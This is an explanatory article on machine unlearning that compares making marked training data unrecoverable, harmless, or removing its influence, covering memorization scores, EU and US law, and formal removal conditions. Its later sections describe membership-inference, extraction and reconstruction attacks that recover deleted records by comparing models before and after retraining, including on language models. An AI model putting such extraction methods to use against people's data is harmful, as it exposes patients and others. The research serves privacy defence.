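# Making Marked Training Data Unrecoverable or Harmless versus Removing Its Influence from a Model

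## Background: what a model keeps from a training point

Machine unlearning means removing the effects of some of the training data from a model that has already been trained. A patient may want their records out of a hospital's model, or an engineer may discover after training that some of the labels were wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary of computer-security terms, uses *machine unlearning* to cover both removing a user's records at their request and removing a capability the developer doesn't want.

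One term therefore covers requests that require different work. Someone who marks training points for removal may want to prevent anyone from recovering those points from the model or singling them out, may want the points to stop causing errors, or may want the model that would have existed if the points had never been in the training data. A model can satisfy one of these requests and fail another because of what training leaves behind from a single point.

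### Training, and why weights have no rows

A model's weights are a large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the model makes few errors on a finite dataset. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) distinguish training from learning, which they define as making few errors on the whole population the dataset samples. Doing well on cases outside the dataset is called generalization. Training usually produces it, though a model can fit its dataset closely and get worse on other cases.

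Each training point shifts many of the same weights that other points shift, whereas a database keeps each record in its own row, where it can be deleted. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can cleanly locate one example in a model's parameters and delete it. An engineer can instead delete the points from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of removal, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal from suppression, which means stopping a model or system from showing information that may still be in its weights, as an output filter does.

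Suppose a clinic trains a text model on 10,000 doctors' letters, and someone later marks 100 of them, all about patients with a rare disease, for removal. Those 100 letters are the forget set, and the other 9,900 are the retain set. The retrained reference is the model the clinic would get by running the same training procedure on the retain set alone.

Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models. The retrained reference is therefore a distribution of possible models, and the measurements below are all probabilities.

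The retrained reference may still contain a good deal of information about the forget set. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without any in-copyright images of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him. Triantafillou and colleagues define the classic version of the problem as removing only the additional knowledge the model gained by training on the forget set. So a correct answer about a removed letter is not by itself a sign that removal failed.

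### How much a model owes to one point

The memorization score measures that additional knowledge for a single point. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced it, and Triantafillou and colleagues write it as

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $D$ is the training dataset, $A$ is the training procedure, and $f$ is a model produced by one run of $A$. Point $i$ has an input $x_i$ and a recorded answer $y_i$. The score is the chance that the model gives the recorded answer when trained on all of $D$, minus the chance that it does so when trained on $D$ without point $i$.

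In a hypothetical test, the clinic covers up one clinical detail in a letter and asks its model to fill it in. For a routine letter, the model answers correctly with probability 0.96 if the letter was in training and 0.94 if it was not, a score of 0.02. For a rare-disease letter, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15, a score of 0.80. Feldman suggests treating an answer as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5, so the rare-disease letter counts as memorized and the routine one does not. The clinic's finished model does about equally well on both letters (0.96 and 0.95), so the clinic could detect this difference only by testing models trained without each letter.

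That comparison makes the score informative, but it takes a lot of computation because models must be trained without the sample. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, describes such models as the cleanest reference, since the subtraction cancels out whatever a model learns about the sample from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so that every image was present for some models and absent for others. 2,000 models were then enough to estimate scores for all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

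Unusual points score highest because nothing else in the data leads to their answers, so the model can give those answers only from memory. Including a point changes little if the model can work out its answer from the other data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photo labeled "chair". A model trained on the photo can reproduce that label, but a model that wasn't will almost certainly give a different answer.

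Feldman argues that a good training procedure stores such oddities because real data has a long tail. Pictures of birds, for instance, cover many combinations of species, angle and background, most of them rare. When a dataset contains only one example of some kind, the procedure cannot distinguish a kind that will recur often enough to matter from one that won't. If it skips all these single examples, it will get the recurring kinds wrong, so a procedure with near-best accuracy has to memorize the useless examples too. In Feldman's example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a procedure that fails to fit them ends up roughly 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible.

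The measurements fit this account. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of 0.3 or more. Leaving those images out of training lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for leaving out the same number at random. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites further support from language tasks, but says it is unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

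A training point can also change the model's answers about other points. Cross-influence measures this, and the formula differs from the memorization score only in the question put to the model, which is now about some other point $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(A, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

Triantafillou and colleagues take the name "cross-influence" from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* by Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025). Their version replaces the point with a random record, while the formula above leaves it out. Their version also compares losses (a measure of error) rather than chances of a correct answer. Feldman and Zhang had used the leave-one-out formula in 2020 to measure the effect of training images on test images. In the clinic, a rare-disease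 letter has high cross-influence if training on it makes the model noticeably better at recognising the disease in somebody else.

Most single training points have very little influence on a model. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which applies the memorization score to text, reports that a typical held-out text receives close to zero influence from any individual training text, since the model learns patterns that many texts share. The exceptions occur among memorized points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, Feldman and Zhang identified the memorized training images that strongly helped the model classify particular test images, and retrained without them. Accuracy on those test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the same few test images.

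Triantafillou and colleagues describe how the effect of retraining without a forget set depends on memorization scores and cross-influence. If both are low, practically nothing changes. If memorization is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses only its answers on the forget set. If both are high, it also gets worse on other cases, which for the clinic could mean future patients with the rare disease. How much worse depends on whether the model can learn the same useful knowledge from the retain set (shared information) or has it only because of the marked letters (attributable information).

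A training point can have a low memorization score and still be recoverable. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. They measured each record's self-influence, which is the memorization score computed from the model's loss. Records with near-duplicates in the set, differing by a word or so, had about a third of the self-influence of unique records. Yet when given the question, the model produced output that matched the true answer about five times as closely for these records as for unique ones, on a standard measure of text overlap. The model had learned the answer from the near-duplicates, so any one record made little difference.

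The same thing can happen inside a forget set. Each of the clinic's scores measures the effect of leaving out one letter while the other 99 rare-disease letters stay in. If two of the marked letters were near copies, each could score close to zero because the model could still learn the answer from the other, yet a model retrained without both would lose the answer. The effect of removing all 100 letters together is therefore not the sum of their scores.

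### Three goals for the clinic's letters

Influence removal would leave the clinic with a model indistinguishable from the retrained reference. Identifiability removal would leave it with a model that may keep other effects of the 100 letters, but from which nobody can recover any of them or tell that a particular one was in the training data. Harm removal applies if the marked letters are wrong or malicious, for example if they give a false dosage. It would stop them from causing errors or unwanted behaviour in the model.

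The terminology is not settled. Triantafillou and colleagues call influence removal "untraining" and use "unlearning" only for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including unmarked instances.

An example from *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) shows how influence removal differs from identifiability removal. A medical model should suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had the disease in the training data. Identifiability removal targets only the model's memory of the patient, not its general medical knowledge. Influence removal must also remove the model's ability to recognise a disease if the model has that ability only because of the marked records.

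### Membership inference, extraction and differential privacy

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given point was in its training data. A common clue is the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for points it trained on. The attacker needs to know something about the person beforehand, but Tonekaboni and colleagues note that a correct guess can still reveal where that person received care. They add that patients whose diagnosis appears only once in the data are easier to re-identify. In the health-record model they tested, training records scored slightly higher than other records, but the difference was not statistically significant.

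Extraction means getting a model to reproduce the content of a training point, for instance by giving it the opening of a letter to continue. This happens with medical text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models, or trained them further, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models became better at diagnosis, but they also regenerated 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records. The researchers read 200 of the outputs and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships.

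Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the distribution of resulting models, usually by adding random noise. Someone who inspects the finished model then has only a limited chance of telling whether a particular record was in the data. Kulynych and colleagues prove that such a guarantee sets the same upper bound on their replace-one version of a record's memorization score and on the advantage that membership inference can gain over guessing. Feldman's argument implies that a model trained this way will do worse on rare cases, because the training procedure cannot memorize them. The protection also weakens when the forget set is large. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a single parameter, $\varepsilon$, sets the strength, and smaller values give more protection. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard bound for $k$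 records is $k\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for one of the clinic's letters, the bound for all 100 is 10.

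## Choosing the goal: what the request and the law ask for

To choose between influence removal, identifiability removal and harm removal, the clinic has to work out whom the model harms and how, which varies with the kind of request. The clinic also has to consider its legal duties, which do not always match the harm.

### Five kinds of request

Suppose a patient with the rare disease asks the clinic to erase their data. The model harms this patient if someone can make it reproduce the letter, or can tell that the letter was in the training data and so learn where the patient received care. Identifiability removal ends both risks. The model might still recognise the disease in other people because of what it learned from the letter, but that exposes nothing about the patient.

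The clinic first has to decide which letters to mark, since a letter about the patient's sister may also mention the patient's diagnosis. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem for image models, where a request might cover only solo portraits or might also include family photos and pictures with the person in the background. They also describe a harm that no choice of letters can prevent. If a user gives the model someone's address and other public details, the model may infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone. Bogen and colleagues think suppression may suit this case better than removal.

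Other people object to their data being used at all. Suppose another hospital sent the clinic some letters for billing, and the clinic trained on them without permission. Identifiability removal would protect the patients in those letters, but the clinic would keep a better model that it had no right to build. Influence removal addresses this complaint because it also removes the attributable information. The clinic can keep the shared information, which the model could also learn from the clinic's own letters.

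A copyright complaint may concern the model's outputs or its training. Copyright protects a work's expression, such as its wording, but not the facts and ideas in it. If a model recites a novel, the author is harmed because people could read the copy instead of buying the book. Identifiability removal then only needs to prevent recovery of the text, since the author loses nothing when someone works out that the novel was in the training data.

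In US law an output can also infringe without being an exact copy if it is "substantially similar" to the work, and there is no formula for deciding that. Removing the marked works may not prevent such outputs. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet Bogen and colleagues show it drawing a recognisable Mickey Mouse, which it learned from people's personal photos. A developer who wants to prevent this needs suppression, and an output filter can block Mickey Mouse only if it has learned what he looks like.

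If the author objects to the training itself, the complaint is about unauthorized use, and the appropriate goal is to remove the data's influence from the model. This assumes the use was unlawful, but it may not have been, because the US doctrine of fair use permits some copying.

Mislabelled or poisoned data harms the people who rely on the model's answers. If some letters give a false dosage, a doctor could follow the model's advice and injure a patient who appears nowhere in the training data. This calls for harm removal, since the patient's safety doesn't depend on whether someone can still tell that the false letters were in the training data.

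Dangerous knowledge fits none of the three goals well. A developer might mark papers on designing viruses because the model could help a user attack the public. The papers are neither wrong nor malicious, so harm removal does not apply. Identifiability removal would hide the papers but keep what the model learned from them. Influence removal works only if the dangerous knowledge is attributable information. Otherwise the model can put it together from ordinary biology and chemistry in the retain set. The developer wants to remove a whole capability, including whatever unmarked points contribute to it, or suppress it. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn such an open-ended aim into a task for an algorithm, and they add that people can misuse outputs that look innocuous.

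| Request | Whom the model harms, and how | Goal that answers the harm | What the model may keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's erasure request | The person, if someone can recover their data or tell that it was in the training data | Identifiability removal | General knowledge, including attributable information |
| A copyright complaint about outputs | The rights holder, through copies that replace the work | The recovery half of identifiability removal, with suppression of close imitations | Facts and ideas |
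| Data used without authorization, including for training on copyrighted works | The people or companies with rights in the data, because the developer benefits from it | Influence removal | Shared information |
| Mislabelled or poisoned data | Anyone affected by the model's wrong or manipulated answers | Harm removal | Anything correct that the points taught |
| Dangerous knowledge | The public, if a user gets help with an attack | None of the three alone: removal of the whole capability, or suppression | Harmless knowledge of the same field |

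One request can fall into two rows. A patient who never agreed to training on their letter may want the clinic to make the letter unrecoverable and to stop benefiting from it.

### Whether the right to erasure reaches a trained model

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people require a controller to erase data about them "without undue delay" if one of the listed grounds applies. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The grounds include that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the controller processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for some research and for legal obligations.

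The article does not mention models. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering both the training examples and any model trained on them, but Bogen and colleagues call that reading "still very much up for debate". They consider it extreme to delete a whole model over one person's request, since data about thousands of other people also shaped it. If the patient has a valid ground and no exception applies, the clinic has to delete the letter from its files. Whether it must also change the model depends on whether the model contains the patient's personal data.

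Suppression has some precedent in EU law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove search results about a person from Google. Google had to stop showing the links on its search pages for EU countries, but not worldwide, and it did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues regard output suppression as the closest equivalent for a generative model. They expect regulators would judge it by whether the developer made a reasonable effort and by how hard the information was to extract.

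California law also requires a business to answer a deletion request within 45 days, or 90 with an extension. The developer of a large model could not retrain it from scratch for every request in that time, but it could collect requests and handle them in one run.

### The anonymity test in Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered in December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, whether models contain personal data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone could still extract it. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to judge each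 model separately.

Paragraph 43 contains the test. A model is anonymous if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into its training:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

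Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else.

This is an identifiability standard and doesn't compare the model with the retrained reference. The clinic's model could pass even if it recognised the rare disease solely because of the 100 marked letters. The models that Li and colleagues trained on the Yale records would fail because they reproduced protected health information. Low memorization scores would not be enough to pass, since near-duplicate records can have low scores and still be easy to extract.

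However, the test covers the whole model, so it is stricter than one patient's request. If the clinic makes the 100 marked letters unrecoverable but someone can extract any of the other 9,900, the model is not anonymous. Retraining on the retain set would not fix that either.

The EDPB lists evidence for regulators to weigh, none of it conclusive alone. They should consider how unique the records are, which counts against the clinic's rare-disease letters, and how much time and money an attacker would need. Who can access the model also matters, because one that anybody can download may need to be more resistant to attack than one that only employees can use. Regulators should also look at tests against known attacks, such as membership inference and the reproduction of training data. The Board cautions that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

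The Board places less emphasis on output filters than on privacy techniques applied during training, such as differential privacy. Filters can make a query less likely to produce personal data, but they may do nothing against someone who has the weights, and the Board wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well. If a regulator cannot confirm from the controller's records that the measures worked, it can find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

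The opinion mentions unlearning as an optional safeguard. A company may use personal data without consent based on a "legitimate interest", provided people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Extra protections can help the company meet this condition. The Board's examples include letting people report that a model has reproduced or memorised their data, so that the company can try unlearning techniques. Another is training the finished model further to try to "remove or suppress" personal data. The Board does not say in these examples whether removal or suppression is preferable.

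### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

The EDPB deals separately with developers who had no legal basis for using the data. A regulator can fine such a developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate. Regulators may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data involved, the cost of a remedy, and whether the developer could put things right by other means, such as retraining.

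If a model was trained unlawfully, the legality of using it depends partly on whether it is anonymous. If it contains personal data and the company that trained it uses it, the earlier breach may make that use unlawful too. If another company takes over the model, regulators should ask whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. But if the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

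A developer could therefore train on data it had no right to use, anonymize the model, and keep the benefit. This does not address the complaint that calls for influence removal. However, regulators can still impose corrective measures for the original training, and the Board says that merely asserting anonymity is not enough.

The Board also does not say that a controller can answer an Article 17 request by anonymizing a model. Its reasoning concerns whether the law applies to the model's later operation. At least one regulator has accepted anonymization as erasure for ordinary records. In December 2018, Austria's data protection authority rejected a complaint against an insurer that had overwritten a former customer's name and contact details with dummy data. The authority held that this counted as erasure even if future technology might allow the data to be reconstructed. Applying the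 same idea to a model would be harder. The insurer could find and overwrite the customer's fields, but the clinic would have to show by testing that nobody could recover the patient's letter from the weights.

### Orders to delete the model itself

Some US regulators' orders have required companies to delete models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement or model destruction. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Its order, *In the Matter of Everalbum*, required the company to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Rohit Chopra,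 then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

A 2022 court order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo followed the same approach. The companies had to destroy the models and algorithms they had built with children's data, which their weight-loss app had collected without proper parental consent. The US government brought the case on the FTC's behalf.

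These orders depend on how a model was developed. Everalbum could not have kept its models by proving that nobody could recover a face from them, although that proof would count heavily under the EDPB's test. The orders target both the data's influence and the company's benefit from it. They take away more than influence removal would, because the company also loses whatever the model learned from data it was entitled to use. The company could regain that by training a new model on the lawful data alone. This new model would be the retrained reference.

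The FTC's approach also differs from the EDPB's in the order of remedies. European regulators treat erasing the whole model as a last resort, for cases where erasing part of the dataset is not possible. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning appeals to policymakers partly as a finer-grained alternative to destroying a model. To serve as that alternative, unlearning would have to remove the data's influence, since otherwise the company would keep some of the benefit.

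### Whether weights can contain copies of a work

A related question in copyright law is whether a work memorised by a model counts as a copy even before anybody prompts the model to produce it. Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics. The court held that the model's parameters contained them in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under UK law, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Both were first-instance rulings, and the courts had different evidence about different kinds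 of model. According to Bogen and colleagues, US courts had so far rejected the claim that models are themselves derivative works.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, an output filter would leave an infringing copy in the weights. Making the lyrics unrecoverable from the model would seem to end that infringement, even if the model kept some general rhyming ability it learned from them. Under the London court's reasoning, weights like those of Stable Diffusion contain no copy to remove, so a rights holder would have to base a claim on the outputs or the training.

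Independently creating a similar work is a defence to infringement, so a developer might also use the retrained reference as evidence, by showing that a model trained without the plaintiff's work produces much the same output. Bogen and colleagues call this argument tempting but incorrect. The retain set may still contain other copies of the work, or works based on it, in which case the output was not independent. The opposite argument, that a different output proves copying, is also weak, because two training runs on identical data can give different outputs.

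### The law as of December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, including the GDPR. One change, whose wording appears in a document from the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would require AI developers to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data, such as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. If they found such data anyway, in a dataset or in a model, they would have to remove it. If removal took "disproportionate effort", they would instead have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's main example of such effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is removing memorised data when that "would require re-engineering the AI system or AI model".

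The proposal would thus add suppression to the GDPR as a fallback. Suppression is weaker than identifiability removal because the data could stay in the weights. The exception would not help the clinic in any case, because it covers health data that ends up in a training set incidentally (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), and the clinic collected its letters on purpose.

In the February 2026 statement *Digital Omnibus*, two EU privacy regulators, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, welcomed the aim of the exception but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* adds that they wanted an explicit condition that the exception applies only when deletion is impossible or disproportionate. They also strongly opposed a separate proposal to narrow the definition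 of personal data. This matters for unlearning because, under a narrower definition, more models would count as containing no personal data and fall outside the GDPR.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that they kept the existing definition (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They also kept the fallback for sensitive data, which KIberblick describes as applying when deletion is not technically possible. This condition sounds stricter than "disproportionate effort", but the wording is a journalist's paraphrase.

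The Council's text would also state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, subject to people's right to object. The privacy group noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues in *AI* that the safeguards add nothing because they would apply anyway. If the provision became law, fewer people could probably argue that a developer had trained on their data unlawfully, which is the argument most likely to lead to an order to delete a model. The EDPB's anonymity test would still matter for what the model reveals about people.

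None of this was law by December 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that.

Regulators have put much of their effort into what developers do before release. Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Much of that work consisted of voluntary discussions with companies about products they had not yet launched. The report's observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for erasure.

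The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported in October 2026 that ten leading AI developers had changed their data-protection practices, or promised to, after it intervened. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business's *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* concern documentation. Anthropic revised a privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and Apple agreed to describe its training purposes and filters in more detail. The ICO also acknowledged that current training methods make it technically hard to comply with UK privacy law, and said it was raising the limits of the law with the government.

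## Stating each goal as a condition that can be checked

A regulator can order a company to remove the influence of some data, or to make a person's data impossible to extract, without saying how close to perfect the result has to be. Researchers use probabilities to specify this. For influence removal, they compare the models a removal procedure produces with the models produced by retraining without the data. For identifiability removal, they measure how often an attacker succeeds.

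### Influence removal

The usual definition borrows its form from differential privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues use a version from a 2021 paper by Neel and colleagues. A removal procedure $U$ meets it if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ and every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

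- $A(D \setminus S)$ is the retrained reference, the result of running the training procedure $A$ on the retain set.
- $U(A(D), S, D)$ is the model after removal. The procedure starts from the original model $A(D)$ and may also use the forget set and the rest of the data.
- $R$ is any collection of models with a property that an observer could check, such as giving the recorded answer for one of the clinic's letters.
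- $\Pr$ is the chance over all the randomness in training and removal.
- $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two chances. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0, about 1.11 when it is 0.1, and about 2.72 when it is 1.
- $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, which matters mostly for rare outcomes.

Suppose 15% of the models retrained without the clinic's 100 letters give the recorded answer for one of those letters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the first inequality allows at most $1.105 \times 0.15 + 0.01$, or 17.6%, of the models after removal to give that answer. The second inequality requires at least $(0.15 - 0.01)/1.105$, or 12.7%, to give it. Removal would have failed if 95% of the models still gave the answer. It would also have failed if none of them did, because 15% of the retrained models do.

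When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and researchers call the removal exact. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving the word "unlearning" for this kind of guarantee and notes that $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is only one way to measure closeness. Researchers can choose another distance and apply it to the models' weights or to their outputs. The choice between weights and outputs matters because two models may answer every tested question alike and still have different weights.

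The definition describes a procedure, so a tester can't confirm it by inspecting one finished model and has to estimate both distributions from many runs. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) gives a common variant in which the reference model also goes through the removal procedure, with an empty forget set. Some procedures add noise to the weights at the end, and under this variant both models receive the same noise.

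### Identifiability removal

Identifiability removal has no agreed formula, but any usable statement of it must specify an attacker, a level of access and a success rate. The description of the attacker should start with what they already know, because someone who has half of a patient's letter can do more than a stranger. Access may mean reading the model's answers, seeing the score it gives to every possible next word, or having its weights, and it may also include an older version of the model.

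For extraction, let $p_i$ be the part of marked text $i$ that the attacker already knows and $s_i$ the part they want. If $B$ is the attacker's method, the condition is

$$\Pr[B(\text{access}, p_i) = s_i] \le \tau \quad \text{for every marked text } i$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable chance of success. In Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, the test gives the model the first 25 tokens of a passage (a token is a word or part of one). The model succeeds if it produces the next 25 exactly while always choosing its most likely next token. An exact match is a narrow criterion. A clinic would also care about an output that changed the wording of a letter but kept the diagnosis, so it might count partial matches or score the sensitive details separately.

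For membership inference, the attacker sees a point and guesses whether it was in the training data. The attacker's advantage is the difference between two rates:

$$\Pr[\text{guesses "in"} \mid \text{marked point}] - \Pr[\text{guesses "in"} \mid \text{unseen point}] \le \gamma$$

An attacker who guesses "in" for 60% of marked points and 50% of unseen ones has an advantage of 0.10. Guessing at random gives an advantage of zero. But an average can hide a serious exposure. If the attacker is certain about one of the clinic's 100 letters and guesses at random about the other 99, the average advantage is only about 0.005. The EDPB's anonymity test applies to every person in the data, so the limit $\gamma$ should apply to each letter as well.

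These conditions don't involve the retrained reference, so a model can meet them and keep any skill it learned from the letters. Harm removal can be checked without the reference or an attacker looking for training points. If some letters give a false dosage, the model must give that dosage no more often than a set limit over a stated range of questions. The range must include questions about patients who appear in none of the letters, because a doctor will ask about new patients.

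### Exact removal can expose the removed point

For example, an organisation publishes a mean of 10 for five people's values: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. When the person with the value 30 asks for its removal, the organisation recomputes the mean from the other four values and gets 5. This is perfect influence removal, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, because the organisation would have published exactly 5 if that person had never taken part.

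Anyone who kept the old mean can now compute the removed value as $5 \times 10 - 4 \times 5 = 30$. Before the request, the mean alone did not reveal this value. An attacker who sees only the new mean learns nothing about it, so whether identifiability removal has succeeded depends on whether the attacker has the old mean.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) was the first study of membership inference from a model's outputs before and after removal. In several of its tests on five datasets, using both sets of outputs worked better than ordinary membership inference, especially on models that generalize well, which usually reveal little about their training points.

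An attacker can sometimes recover the whole deleted record. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) deleted one record at a time from the training data of simple models and fully retrained them. Their attacker had the weights from before and after, plus public data resembling the training data, but not the training data itself. For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, the attacker recovered the deleted record almost perfectly, because the change in the weights depends on that record in a known way, much as the change in a mean depends on the value removed. Ordinary membership inference on one such model had done little better than guessing. The attack also produced recognisable copies of deleted images from somewhat larger models. The researchers conclude that retraining needs an additional protection such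 as differential privacy.

With language models the gain is smaller but still large. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two existing models on standard test collections, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each removed passage and could see the models' scores for possible next tokens. On one collection, MUSE, the attacker reproduced this share of the second halves exactly:

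| What the attacker can use | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Original model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

For Llama2-7B, most of the exposure came from the original model, and deletion added about five percentage points. For Phi-1.5, deletion more than doubled the exposure. Wu and colleagues also found that deletion added less when the original model had been trained for longer and so had memorized more. The retrained models alone revealed almost nothing, which is reassuring for a developer who never gave outsiders access to the original. A developer who has published the weights cannot rely on that, because users keep copies. Even if people can only query the model, an attacker may have saved its earlier scores.

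Learning that a point was deleted can itself be harmful, for instance if only patients of one clinic could have asked for deletion. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) therefore treats deletion inference separately from reconstruction. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, the paper shows that an attacker can recover all of a deleted example's features using only queries to the model before and after the deletion.

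Deletion can also expose people who did not ask to be deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose the organisation publishes the median of the same five values, which is 6. It then removes the person whose value is 30, leaving four values. If it defines the median as the lower of the two middle values, the median becomes 4, which is the exact value of someone who made no request.

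Unlike publishing an exact median, which always reveals one person's value, the task that Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe is safe for an organisation to do once but not repeatedly. Other people each hold a different whole number, and the attacker contributes copies of every number that anyone might hold, in multiples of three. The organisation then publishes, with some noise, how many numbers have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If the attacker deletes two copies of the number 17, the count of 17s leaves a remainder of 2 if somebody else holds a 17, and 1 otherwise. By doing this for many numbers at once, the attacker learns roughly how many of them other people hold. Enough such counts reveal nearly everybody's number unless the noise is large.

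In this version the attacker needs far more records than everyone else combined. A refined version needs only a few, and that number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The organisation could have published a single answer with strong differential privacy, and the leak occurs only because it recomputes the answer after each deletion.

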